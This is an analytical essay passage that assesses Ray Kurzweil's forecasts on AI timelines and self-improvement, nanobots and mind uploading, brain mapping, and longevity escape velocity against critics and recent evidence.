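In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, accepted most of what Allen and Greaves had denied. He expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, but gave six reasons for doubting that it would then improve itself exponentially.

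Walsh first argues that faster chips alone won't produce intelligence, just as a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. He is right, and AI companies did much more than speed up old programs. But computing power mattered more than his comparison suggests, because it allowed them to train much larger networks on much more data. Walsh himself quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who said that neural networks had failed at recognising continuous speech because "they were not big enough".

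Walsh also sees nothing special about the human level, which is a range of points on a scale of intelligence that runs from cockroaches upwards. AI's uneven abilities in 2026 support this view. A system that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis but misreads a simple picture isn't approaching a single human level, so any one date for reaching it is a simplification. This is as much a problem for Kurzweil as for anyone who expects an intelligence explosion when AI reaches that level.

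Walsh considers his argument about self-improvement one of the strongest. Getting better at a task is different from getting better at learning, which people find much harder. In 2016 he wrote that every improvement in deep learning had come from human ingenuity. An AI researcher in Scroll.in added that nobody had ever built a computer system that could keep improving itself. This has started to change. Anthropic, using ratings from its own models, estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervise the work, so this does not refute Walsh's argument, but AI now contributes to its own improvement.

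Walsh also argues that returns may diminish. If each generation of AI improves by only half as much as the one before, the gains add up as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, and the system never becomes more than twice as intelligent as it was at the start. The arithmetic is right, but if each gain were 10 per cent larger than the last, there would be no ceiling, and Walsh gives no evidence about which case is more likely.

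He adds that physical laws may limit intelligence, though he sees no reason to think that people are close to the limit. His last point, that even exponential growth in computing can't keep up with problems whose difficulty grows even faster, has held up very well. AI proved that VP ≠ VNP, which means that one kind of calculation can't be done with a manageable number of additions and multiplications, however clever the programmer is. This limit applies to AI too.

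The philosopher David Thorstad presents evidence that increases in computing power bring diminishing returns. Exponential growth in computing power, for example, has brought only roughly linear gains in chess programs' ratings. If intelligence in general works like this, an AI would improve by only a fixed amount each time it doubled its computing power, and an intelligence explosion would need something besides more computing power to drive it.

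Walsh points out that how disappointing a linear gain is depends on the scale, and chess ratings use a logarithmic one. If each doubling of computing power adds 60 rating points, then after five doublings the new program leads the old one by 300 rating points and scores about 5.6 game points for every one the old program scores. After ten doublings, the ratio is about 32 to 1. The rating rises linearly while the ratio grows exponentially, and neither is obviously the true measure of intelligence.

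Steady gains are also enough to reach human level, as they were in chess. Thorstad's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt a sudden intelligence explosion, but it does little to undermine the 2029 forecast.

### A good date from a wrong method

Companies made progress by training large neural networks to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, then training them further by rewarding good answers and correct solutions. The networks took their name and some early inspiration from the brain, but their contents came from this training rather than from brain scans.

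Cheap hardware also didn't contribute in quite the way Kurzweil predicted. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have dominated the recent growth in what models can do, and that training most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations. A brain working at the speed Kurzweil assumed in 1999 would take about 160 years to perform 10^26 operations. $1,000 worth of average AI chips from the end of 2025 would take more than 17,000 years. The companies spent far more money than a household has, rather than waiting for a brain's worth of computing to become affordable to one.

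Kurzweil's defenders can say that the method never mattered, because researchers who get stuck on one method will look for another, which is roughly what happened. Kurzweil was also right that AI needed far more computing power than anyone had in 1999, and Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

But Kurzweil allowed nine years for software based on a forecast about neuroscience that failed. If human-level AI does arrive by 2029, he will have been partly lucky. Forecasters have offered many dates for it since the 1960s, and some were bound to be close. One way to separate skill from luck is to check which part of the reasoning worked, because only that part deserves more trust afterwards. Success in 2029 would support Kurzweil's view that growing computing power and investment make AI more capable, but not his expectations about brain scanning,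 on which his forecasts of copied minds depend.

### 2029 or 2050

People who study the question still disagree by decades. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters, who have outstanding records in past forecasting tournaments. It asked them when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens this century. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

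Anthropic reported in *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) that 91 per cent of the employees who responded expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly about the future. The employees see new models early, but they also chose to work at an AI company, so they are probably more optimistic than average.

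| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, since 1999 | Human-level AI | 2029 |
| Metaculus users, on Barnett's page | AI passes a long Turing test with informed, adversarial judges | May 2029 |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Experts, 2026 | The same | 2050 |
| Walsh, 2016 | Superhuman AI | 2046 to 2056 |

Some of the gap arises because the forecasts concern different events. AI lagging in just one occupation would delay the milestone in the institute's survey, whereas a single brilliant result would satisfy Anthropic's question. Timing also contributes, because the institute polled its panel in April and May, before the autumn's mathematical results. Still, the superforecasters have good track records, and their answer is a reason not to treat 2029 as settled.

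The critics have mostly done worse than the forecast they criticised. In passages reprinted in *Existential risk from AI*, Allen and Greaves expected the singularity to be "a very long time coming". In 2025 Becker still judged human-level AI to be very far off, and the next year AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson's review of Kurzweil's 2005 book, was kinder than most, calling him "a humane idealist" and not a fanatic. Eighteen years after the review, Aaronson wrote about AI-written proofs in his own field, computational complexity.

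None of these critics has been refuted outright, because human-level AI in the full sense doesn't exist yet. But most of them gave no probabilities, and "very far off" leaves as little room for error as Kurzweil's "will". Suppose that in 2011 Kurzweil had given the 2029 forecast a 95 per cent chance and a critic had given it 5 per cent. One would end up with a Brier score of 0.0025 and the other with 0.90, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A more cautious critic who said 30 per cent would score 0.09 if the forecast failed and 0.49 if it succeeded. Given what anyone knew in 2011, the cautious critic's position was the most defensible of the three.

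Kurzweil's 2029 forecast has written rules, a $20,000 stake and a final test three years from now. Myers's accusation that Kurzweil chooses dates so far ahead that nobody will remember to hold him to them doesn't fit this forecast well. Kapor is the only critic who has agreed to anything similar.

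## Nanobots, brain scanning and copied minds by the 2030s and 2040s

Kurzweil predicts that nanobots of a kind nobody has built will connect brains to computers in the 2030s and multiply intelligence a millionfold by 2045. He also expects them to record a brain's contents from the inside so that a computer can run a copy of the mind, which transhumanists call mind uploading.

Kurzweil also plans to recreate his late father. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he keeps 50 boxes of his father's letters, music, bills and other papers. He expects an AI to combine them with DNA that nanobots collect from the grave and memories that nanobots read from the brains of people who knew his father. If each box holds 2,500 pages of 2,000 characters, the boxes contain about 250 million characters. A brain has about 100 trillion connections, or 400,000 for every character in the boxes, and no record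 exists of how his father's were arranged. An AI might build a convincing imitation from the papers, but nobody could check the parts it made up.

Even with working nanobots, the millionfold gain would take 20 doublings. At the rate Epoch AI measured for computing power per dollar, that would take 34 years, while Kurzweil allows 15 years at most. Spending more money could shorten that time, but nobody knows how much intelligence a given amount of computing would add to a brain, or how much information the connection could carry.

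### Fingers, enzymes and factories

The science writer Philip Ball recalls in Globeistan's *Techno-pipe dreams* that nanotechnology inspired the same kind of utopian and dystopian forecasts at the end of the twentieth century that AI inspires now. Many of them originated in Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Drexler proposed the molecular assembler, a device that would build objects with atomic precision by holding reactive molecules in the right positions to bond.

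Enthusiasts imagined an assembler placing up to a billion atoms per second. At that speed, one assembler would need about 19 million years to make 12 grams of diamond, which contain 6 × 10^23 atoms. The usual solution was for assemblers to copy themselves first. After 40 rounds of doubling, about a trillion assemblers would finish the diamond in nine minutes.

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought such an assembler could not work. In a 1997 interview with Pescovitz, in *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, he said that a chemical reaction usually involves 10 or 20 neighbouring atoms, each of which can move in three directions, so an assembler has to control up to 60 movements at once.

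In the same interview Smalley named two problems, "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". He explained them more fully in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (Scientific American, 2001), which Finney (2001) quoted at length on a mailing list. The first problem is lack of room. The reaction takes place in a space about one nanometre (a billionth of a metre) across, and an assembler would need a separate finger for every atom it controls. The fingers would not fit because they are themselves made of atoms. The second problem is that an atom would stick to the finger holding it, so the assembler often couldn't release it in the right place. Smalley concluded that nanobots of this kind would never arrive.

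Drexler replied in an open letter. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) includes it and the three letters that followed. He said he had never proposed fingers that grip single atoms. His assemblers would position whole molecules, whose atoms are already bonded together. Enzymes do precise chemistry without fingers, as do ribosomes, the structures that build proteins in cells.

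Drexler had said only that assemblers, like enzymes, don't need fingers, but Smalley took him to mean that assemblers would use something like enzymes. Smalley objected that enzymes work only in water, so an assembler that relied on them could never make steel or a silicon crystal. This was an overstatement, because chemists had found in the 1980s that some enzymes also work in organic solvents. But he was right to ask what chemistry an assembler would use to make things that no living cell can make.

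Drexler answered by describing a desktop factory without enzymes, where computers control conveyors and positioning devices. Molecules would meet only where the machinery brought them together, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together produces a reaction, but thought it would usually be the wrong one. He had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would be reliable.

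Smalley and Drexler disagreed mainly about the length of that list, and neither could settle the question. Drexler had calculations but no machine, and Smalley had good reasons to expect that building one would be difficult but no proof that it was impossible. Researchers at IBM had spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms in 1989, so a tool that sticks to atoms can sometimes release them. However, they used the needle of a large microscope, working close to absolute zero, and the atoms only rested on a surface without forming the strong bonds that a solid object needs.

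In his first letter, Drexler quoted Smalley's remark that scientists who call something possible probably underestimate how long it will take, and that those who call it impossible are probably wrong. Kurzweil's forecasts illustrate this tendency to underestimate. Kurzweil (2003) took Drexler's side in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* and predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would provide tools to fight poverty, pollution and disease. In 2005 he expected "full molecular nanotechnology" around 2025, a date that has passed without anyone building an assembler.

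Even if someone built a working assembler, Kurzweil's nanobots would still need their own design, power supply and safety tests before they could travel through blood and read neurons. Drexler told Smalley that the factories he proposed contained no swarms of roaming nanobots.

### A submarine in a world of tar

The British physicist Richard Jones takes a position between Drexler's and Smalley's. In Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology*, he writes that Drexler's approach doesn't seem to contradict any physical law but is the least likely to deliver results. Drexler wants to shrink cogs, gears and bearings, and Jones objects that human-scale engineering works less and less well as machines get smaller.

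The first difficulty is viscosity. Physicists compare a moving object's inertia with the drag of the fluid around it by calculating the Reynolds number:

Reynolds number = density × speed × size / viscosity

The Reynolds number, the ratio of inertial to viscous forces in a fluid, is over a million for a person swimming in a pool. It is about 0.00001 for a machine one micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) long that swims ten times its own length each second. The machine therefore stops almost the instant its motor does, whereas a person glides after each stroke.

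Water molecules also constantly knock small objects about, an effect called Brownian motion. In one second, a sphere 100 nanometres across typically drifts about three micrometres in any given direction, or 30 times its own width. These collisions also make the parts inside a tiny machine bend and shake, so they can't fit together as closely as the parts of an engine. Because surface forces are strong at this scale, a tiny submarine would probably stick to the first surface it touched.

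Cells have the same problems and make use of them. Brownian motion brings their molecules together, and sticky surfaces help the molecules assemble themselves into larger structures. Proteins do mechanical work by changing shape. Jones concludes that engineers should copy these methods and use soft materials. He agrees with Drexler that cells prove molecular machines are possible, but thinks Drexler drew the wrong lesson from them.

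Drexler's supporters can reply that a sealed, dry factory made of stiff diamond avoids much of this. That is a fair answer for a factory, but a nanobot in a capillary has to move, sense and communicate in blood. Some people have also overstated Jones's case. When IEEE Spectrum published an article of his in 2008, its contents page said that tiny medical robots "violate the laws of physics". Foresight Institute's *Which way(s) to advanced nanotechnology?* points out that the article itself had a milder subtitle about biological nanobots that could repair and improve the body.

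Twenty years after Kurzweil's 2005 book, Jones asked in *The slow road to digital matter* why Drexler's programme had made so little progress. Some of its supporters blame a hostile scientific establishment. Jones doubts this, because proving a Nobel laureate wrong helps a scientist's career, and American quarrels didn't constrain researchers in China. He listed six practical obstacles in 2005 and sees little progress on them since. Meanwhile, methods closer to biology have produced synthetic molecular motors, self-folding DNA structures, and the fatty particles that carry the genetic material in Covid vaccines.

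Many people in Silicon Valley now expect AI to solve the remaining problems. Jones thinks that might work if politics caused the delay, but he is less sure that AI can fix a design that works against the physics. AI's successes in mathematics don't settle the question, because a computer can check a proof by itself, whereas someone has to build and test a molecular machine. AI has already helped researchers design new proteins, which is progress on the approach Jones recommends.

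### The smallest robots of 2025 and 2026

In December 2025, engineers at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan announced the smallest robots yet that can run a program and act on their own. Penn Engineering's *Penn and Michigan Create World’s Smallest Programmable, Autonomous Robots* (2025) gives their size as about 200 by 300 by 50 micrometres, smaller than a grain of salt. Each robot costs a cent and carries a processor, memory, a temperature sensor and solar panels. It swims at up to one body length per second by creating an electric field that moves the water around it. It reports temperatures through a pattern of movements that researchers watch under a microscope.

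Brain capillaries are less than 10 micrometres wide, so even the robot's thinnest side is at least five times too thick. A robot 50 times smaller in every direction would fit, but its solar panels would have 1/2,500 of the area, so its power would fall from 75 nanowatts to 0.03. It would also need a new way to report, because it currently does so through movements that nobody could see inside a skull.

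Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have put electronic devices into the brains of mice without surgery. MIT News' *New therapeutic brain implants could defy the need for surgery* explains that they bonded the devices to immune cells that seek out inflammation, then injected them into the blood. The cells carried the devices through the blood-brain barrier, the layer of cells that keeps most substances out of the brain. Each device is 10 micrometres across, according to The Scientist's *Cell-Electronic Hybrid Chips Could Enable Surgery-Free Brain Implants*. When lit with near-infrared light, the devices stimulate nearby neurons.

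This is the closest anyone has come to Kurzweil's idea, and it worked because a living cell did the navigating, much as Jones would expect. The devices stimulate neurons but can't yet sense anything, so they can't read a mind. The group hoped to begin human trials within three years. In July 2026, a page from the NIH Common Fund, an American research funder, still treated safety and effectiveness in humans as open questions.

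The newest devices are much smaller. *Scientists develop nanorobots to deliver drugs to brain, potentially treat tumours* (WAM, November 2026) describes the California Institute of Technology's BrainBots, which are about 250 nanometres across. Near-infrared light heats a chemical inside them, releasing gas that pushes them towards the blood-brain barrier. In mice with brain tumours, the light increased the amount of drug reaching the brain about fivefold. Newsbomb, a Greek news site, adds that only a fraction of the BrainBots reach the brain, and that organs such as the liver and spleen should break down the rest. Roslyn Bill, a biotechnologist at Aston University quoted in *Scientists develop tiny robots to deliver medicine directly to brain* (2026), called the results encouraging but said more work was needed to find out whether the method works in people.

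The same month, *Scientists invent tiny robots that may dissolve blood clots 10 times faster* (Atkinson, 2026) described robots that tumble through blood vessels, which are also in early animal tests. These are promising medical tools, but the word "robot" overstates what a BrainBot is, a drug capsule with a gas engine. Thirteen years before Kurzweil's deadline, the end of the 2030s, the Pennsylvania robot has a computer but can't fit in a capillary, and the devices that reach the brain have no computer.

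### Scans of living brains and maps of dead ones

Kurzweil claimed in 2005 that the resolution of non-invasive brain scans was doubling every year. An ordinary magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan at that time divided the brain into cubes about one millimetre across. Twenty yearly doublings would have made the cubes a million times smaller in volume by 2025, with sides of about 10 micrometres, roughly the size of a neuron's cell body.

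Scanners have improved far more slowly. In 2024 French researchers released the first images of living human brains from Iseult, an MRI machine with an exceptionally strong magnet. Each element of the image measured 0.2 by 0.2 by 1 millimetre, 1/25 the volume of the 2005 cube. Resolution therefore doubled about once every four years, and even this overstates the progress, because the comparison is between a record-breaking machine and an ordinary one.

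The physics of MRI makes a yearly doubling of resolution hard to sustain. Halving the volume of tissue in each image element halves the signal, and the scanner has to average four times as many measurements to compensate. One element of an Iseult image still covers several hundred neurons and about six million connections. Kurzweil planned to get finer detail by sending nanobots to scan the brain from inside, so his forecast of copied minds also depends on nanobots.

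Researchers can already see individual connections between neurons in dead brain tissue. They cut the tissue into thousands of very thin slices and photograph each one with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. In October 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. The corrections took about 33 person-years.

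In April 2025 another large collaboration, MICrONS, published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. Another fly map, published that October, covers the roughly 166,000 neurons in a male's brain and nerve cord.

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 600,000 times as many as the FlyWire map of an adult fly's brain. Extrapolating from past maps gives very different dates for mapping a human brain, depending on the starting point. The first complete wiring map, of a worm with 302 neurons, appeared in 1986, and an exponential curve from the worm to the adult fly reaches the human brain in about 2107. Starting from the fly larva mapped in 2023, with 3,016 neurons, gives about 2030. Storing the data would also be a huge task. Researchers at Harvard and Google needed 1.4 million gigabytes for a cubic millimetre of human cortex in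 2024, and a whole brain is more than a million times larger.

### How much detail a copy needs

A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but it doesn't directly show how strong each connection is, how the chemicals that spread through the brain change its behaviour, or how a neuron will respond to a signal. Neuroscientists have had the worm's map for 40 years and still can't reproduce all of the worm's behaviour in a computer. The MICrONS researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos to compare wiring with function.

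Still, wiring alone can reveal a surprising amount. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated the fly's brain using its wiring map, a guess at which connections excite and which inhibit, and a very simple model of a neuron. The simulation correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in tasting sugar and starting to feed. This is good evidence that a map can explain a reflex, but weaker evidence about memories, which probably depend on fine differences between connections that the simple model left out.

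Jones thinks a copy would need to include the brain's molecules. Engineers can simulate a computer chip without tracking its electrons because its designers kept the logic separate from the physics. No evolutionary pressure favored the same separation in the brain. A copied person would also have to keep learning, and learning physically changes the brain, so the simulation would need a model of those changes as well as a snapshot of the brain.

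In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated how much computing power simulating a brain would take at different levels of detail, and when $1 million would buy that much.

| What the simulation tracks | Operations per second | Year when $1 million buys it |
|---|---|---|
| Signals between simple model neurons | 10^18 | 2019 |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10^22 | 2033 |
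| The chemistry of metabolism | 10^25 | 2044 |
| Proteins | 10^26 | 2048 |
| Single molecules | 10^43 | 2111 |

Most of the experts at Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop expected the answer to lie in the first three rows. Those rows differ by a factor of ten million, or about 40 years of progress at the rate Epoch AI measured. The dates also look early. At the end of 2025, $1 million worth of average AI chips performed about 1.8 × 10^17 operations per second, less than a fifth of what Sandberg and Bostrom expected that sum to buy in 2019.

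Kurzweil proposed learning the general principles of each brain region. That might be enough to build an intelligent machine, but people's brains share those principles, so copying one person requires the details that make their brain different from everyone else's.

### How "if" turns into "when"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objects instead to how people argue about these technologies. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) describes statements that begin with a possible technology and end with a consequence that seems to need attention now. Once people turn to the consequence, they stop asking whether the claim about the technology is true.

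One of Nordmann's examples is the claim that machines connected directly to the brain would threaten privacy if they could read thoughts. The claim is reasonable, but in 2006 a conference of legal and data-protection experts went straight from it to discussing how the law should protect images of the brain. Nordmann objects that ethical attention is scarce, and that time spent on an imagined future is taken from technologies that already exist. Jones, who met him at a meeting on the ethics of human enhancement, recalls in *Against nanoethics* that Nordmann began by saying he wasn't really in favour of studying the subject at all.

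Nordmann also distinguishes physical possibility, or what the laws of nature allow, from technical possibility, or what people can build. This distinction clarifies much of the assembler debate. Smalley denied that assemblers were physically possible, but proving him wrong would not show that anyone can build one, let alone by 2025.

Kurzweil's 2001 essay slides from "if" to "when". He asks what a thousand scientists "would" accomplish if each were a thousand times more intelligent than today's and worked a thousand times faster. He answers that they would find ways to become more intelligent still. He then writes, "When the scientists evolve to be a million times more intelligent", and concludes that an hour would then bring a century of progress. His next paragraph opens, "This, then, is the Singularity." He gives no argument between the question and that conclusion that such scientists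 will exist.

"When" could still be part of the thought experiment, and Kurzweil argues elsewhere in the essay that such minds are coming. But the passage defines an event that he forecasts without an "if". A million hours is about 114 years, so the century of progress follows if research requires only thinking, but a scientist who thinks a million times faster still has to wait for cells to grow.

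Nordmann's scepticism has a mixed record of its own. He criticised the minutes of a workshop on brain implants, which noted that paralysed patients could send 2 bits per minute to a computer in 2002 and 40 a few years later. At a similar rate of progress, the minutes suggested, they might communicate at the speed of speech by 2020. Nordmann doubted that any trend led from selecting letters by concentration to anything like speech. In 2023 two American teams used implants to turn paralysed patients' attempts to speak into text at 62 and 78 words per minute, about half the speed of conversation. The workshop was only a few years too optimistic. (The implants decode the brain's instructions to the muscles of speech, so Nordmann may still be right that nobody has located a thought.)

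People also have good reason to prepare for some unlikely events, as they do when they insure a house. But an insurer first estimates how likely a fire is, and the arguments Nordmann criticises include no such estimate.

### Five steps at 80 per cent

Copying a living person's mind by Kurzweil's route takes at least five steps:

1. Engineers build nanobots that work inside capillaries.
2. The nanobots safely record the whole brain in enough detail.
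3. Scientists learn which details matter and how to simulate them.
4. Computers become powerful enough to run the simulation.
5. The simulation thinks and remembers as the person did.

Suppose each step has an 80 per cent chance of happening by 2045, which is generous for the first two. If the steps are independent, the chance of all five happening is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so the full forecast is unlikely even though each step is likely.

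A defender of Kurzweil can reply that the steps are not independent. Very capable AI would help with all of them, so success at one makes success at the others more likely. The correct calculation multiplies the chances of each step given that the earlier ones have succeeded. If the first step has an 80 per cent chance and each of the four later ones has a 95 per cent chance, the total is 65 per cent. The total can never be higher than the chance of the least likely step.

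Multiplication is also easy to abuse. Someone who divided the same project into twenty steps and still gave each an 80 per cent chance would get about a 1 per cent chance of overall success. Smaller steps should each be more likely to succeed, and a critic who forgets this can make almost any achievement look impossible.

Researchers might also scan a brain without nanobots, by slicing and photographing it after death, as they do with flies. Suppose this method also has an independent 80 per cent chance of working for a human brain by 2045. The chance that at least one of the two methods provides a scan is then about 93 per cent, up from 64 per cent for nanobots alone. But the chance that the last three steps all succeed is still 51 per cent, so the overall chance rises only to about 48 per cent, and adding more scanning methods could not raise it above 51 per cent.

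Alternative routes have helped AI much more than they have helped mind copying, because a machine can be intelligent without resembling any brain, while a copy of a person has to resemble that person's brain.

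## Life extension that outruns ageing by about 2030

Anyone who hopes to have their mind copied has to stay alive until the technology works. Kurzweil (2024), in *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here’s how*, expects new drugs and better nutrition to keep people alive through the 2020s, medical nanobots to take over in the 2030s, and backup copies of minds to follow in the mid-2040s. His date for longevity escape velocity falls before most of the nanobots' work begins, so people would have to reach it almost entirely through drugs.

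### From 2011 to 2032

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that medicine would be adding more than a year of life expectancy every year "within ten years". Five years later, in Scientific American's *Reprogramming Biology*, he predicted this within fifteen years. The Week's *The forever man* reports that he again predicted it within fifteen years at the age of 65. In a 2016 Playboy interview, partly reprinted by Business Insider, he said it would happen around 2029 and explained that he meant remaining life expectancy, not life expectancy at birth.

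In 2024, Kurzweil still gave 2029 as the date when life extension would outrun ageing, but only "if you're diligent", according to *Machines of Loving Grace*, which cites his remarks at a festival. By October 2025 his date was "roughly 2032", according to MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*, and he has kept to it in 2026.

| Year of forecast | Date for escape velocity | Years ahead |
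|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2011 | 10 |
| 2006 | 2021 | 15 |
| 2013 | 2028 | 15 |
| 2016 | 2029 | 13 |
| 2024 | 2029 or 2030, for the diligent | 5 or 6 |
| 2025 | 2032, starting with the diligent | 7 |

Luu complains that Kurzweil's date for life extension to outrun ageing moves back by more than a year every year. That was true up to 2016, when the date had moved back 18 years in 15 years. Since then it has moved back only about three years in nine, so it is now getting closer.

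The claim has also become narrower. In 2001 Kurzweil made no exception for people who neglect their health, whereas now he expects life extension to outrun ageing first for the most diligent. But diligence mostly brings a one-time gain, such as the ten years that someone may add to their life by giving up smoking. The life expectancy of the richest 1 per cent of Americans gives an idea of what the best care and habits achieve. In 2014 it was 89 for women and 87 for men, according to *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article from a foundation that supports longevity research. An average woman in Hong Kong lives about as long.

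### Life expectancy at birth and at 65

To support his 2001 forecast, Kurzweil wrote that human longevity had grown by a few days a year in the eighteenth century and a couple of weeks a year in the nineteenth, and was now growing by "almost a half a year every year". Luu checked the last figure and found that life expectancy was rising by about 0.2 years a year in the United States, 0.1 in groups that already lived longer, and 0.3 worldwide, where much of the gain came from preventing unusually early deaths. A plot of the figures since 1950 shows a roughly straight line that tends to flatten, with no sign of the acceleration Kurzweil described.

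Life expectancy at birth is a poor guide to ageing, even when it is measured accurately. If one baby in five died at birth and everyone else died at 60, life expectancy would be 48. Saving all the babies would raise it to 60, but no adult would live longer. Much of the twentieth century's progress was of this kind. In the United States, life expectancy at birth rose from 47 in 1900 to 77 in 2000, but remaining life expectancy at 65 rose only from about 12 years to 18. Since 2000, both figures have risen by about one month per year.

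Kurzweil's own estimate is higher. In 2024 he told Time magazine that science gives people back roughly four months for every year they live, and Business Today (2026) reports his latest figure as about five. Both are lower than the six months he claimed in 2001, although that figure may have referred to life expectancy at birth.

The way life expectancy is calculated could explain much of the difference between Kurzweil's estimate of four or five months and the measured one month. According to Channel 24, a Ukrainian news site, the US Social Security Administration gives a man of 60 another 21.79 years and a man of 61 another 21.04. The table assumes that death rates never improve, yet a man who survives the year loses only nine months of life expectancy instead of twelve, because he is no longer at risk of dying at 60. If Kurzweil's figure includes that three-month difference, medicine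 contributes only one or two months.

### Eight per cent a year

From about the age of 30, a person's risk of dying within a year doubles roughly every eight years. The actuary Benjamin Gompertz described this pattern in 1825. As a formula, with A as a constant that differs between populations:

yearly risk at age x = A × 2^(x/8)

Each birthday therefore multiplies the risk by 2^(1/8), or about 1.09. To cancel that out, medicine would have to cut death rates at every age by 8.3 per cent (1 − 1/1.09) in a year. A 61-year-old next year would then face the same risk as a 60-year-old this year. Death rates would have to fall by another 8.3 per cent each year after that to keep people's risk level.

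Aubrey de Grey made this argument in *Escape Velocity* (2004) with a slightly steeper curve, on which the risk rises by about 10 per cent a year. He called the required fall "actuarial escape velocity". The New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025) credits him with coining the more familiar "longevity escape velocity" in the same year.

A smaller fall in death rates offsets only part of a year's ageing. If rates drop by 2 per cent in a year, people of any age face the same risk of dying as people 2.8 months younger did the year before. The same conversion shows what Kurzweil's estimates would require.

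| | Yearly fall in death rates | Months given back per year |
|---|---|---|
| United States, average for 1935–2010 | 1.2% | 1.7 |
| Upper limit in the forecasts de Grey criticised | 2% | 2.8 |
| Kurzweil's estimate in 2024 | 2.8% | 4 |
| Kurzweil's estimate in 2026 | 3.5% | 5 |
| Staying level with ageing | 8.3% | 12 |

American death rates, adjusted for the ageing of the population, fell by 60 per cent between 1935 and 2010. Antibiotics, heart surgery and drugs for high blood pressure all arrived in that period. At escape velocity, medicine would have to achieve the same fall in less than eleven years, then repeat it in the next eleven.

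Even then, people who were already old would gain little if their risk of dying merely stopped rising. Kurzweil will turn 84 in 2032. An average American man of 84 has about a 9 per cent chance of dying within a year, and if that risk stayed constant, he would have an even chance of dying within about seven years. Kurzweil may well be healthier than average, but he would still need death rates to fall much faster than 8.3 per cent a year.

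De Grey concluded from this that people who get the first treatments only just in time may live 20 or 30 years longer than their parents, while those a little younger never become frail. He calculated that if death rates fell by 10 per cent every year indefinitely, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150. Someone whose yearly risk of death stayed at 0.1 per cent, typical of young adults in rich countries, would indeed have about a 40 per cent chance of living another 900 years. The doubtful assumption is that death rates would keep falling indefinitely.

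### The longest-lived countries since 1990

S. Jay Olshansky, an epidemiologist at the University of Illinois Chicago, argued in 1990 that life expectancy was approaching a ceiling of about 85. Life expectancy for women in Japan and Hong Kong has since passed 85, but no large population of men and women combined has gone far beyond it. In 2024 he and colleagues published "Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century", an analysis of death records from the United States, Hong Kong and the eight countries where people live longest. Life expectancy at birth in the longest-lived populations had risen by an average of 6.5 years since 1990, according to the university's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*. That is about 0.22 years per year, and the pace was slowing in most places.

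The study defines "radical" life extension modestly, as a gain of about 0.3 years of life expectancy per calendar year. The researchers found that no rich country had sustained even that pace since the late twentieth century. They also calculated that each further year is harder to gain. Raising men's life expectancy from 82 to 83 would take a 9.5 per cent cut in deaths from all causes, close to what the doubling rule predicts. Raising women's from 88 to 89 would take a 20.3 per cent cut. At present death rates, 5.1 per cent of girls and 1.8 per cent of boys born in these places will reach 100.

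Harvard biologist William Mair says in *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2024) that the maximum lifespan did not change while the average rose. Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122, still holds the record.

De Grey accepted the data but called the paper an "appalling example" of one whose contents don't support its title. He argued that a slowdown under existing medicine doesn't make a breakthrough against ageing implausible. He is right about that, and Olshansky's team said much the same in the paper. Olshansky calls the limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall", and wants more research on slowing ageing itself. They disagree mainly about how likely a breakthrough is and how soon it could come.

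De Grey had earlier pointed out that ordinary life expectancy understates how long people will actually live, because it assumes today's death rates will never improve. In a second study, Héctor Pifarré i Arolas and two colleagues avoided this problem by forecasting death rates in 23 rich countries with six different methods. They concluded that no generation born after 1939 will live to 100 on average, according to the La Follette School of Public Affairs' *New research reveals longevity gains slowing, life expectancy of 100 unlikely*. But all six methods rely on past deaths, so they can't account for a kind of medicine that doesn't exist yet.

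Steven Austad, a biologist in Alabama, does expect that kind of medicine. In 2000 he bet Olshansky that someone already alive would reach 150. Both men agreed that this would take a breakthrough, probably by the middle of the century. So even Austad allows about twenty years more than Kurzweil.

### De Grey's repairs and a $20,000 challenge

De Grey's plan for such a breakthrough treats ageing as seven kinds of damage that the body does to itself by staying alive. These include lost cells that the body doesn't replace, mutations, and waste that builds up inside and between cells. De Grey wants to repair this damage periodically, as a mechanic maintains an old car, instead of trying to slow it with drugs that imitate a low-calorie diet.

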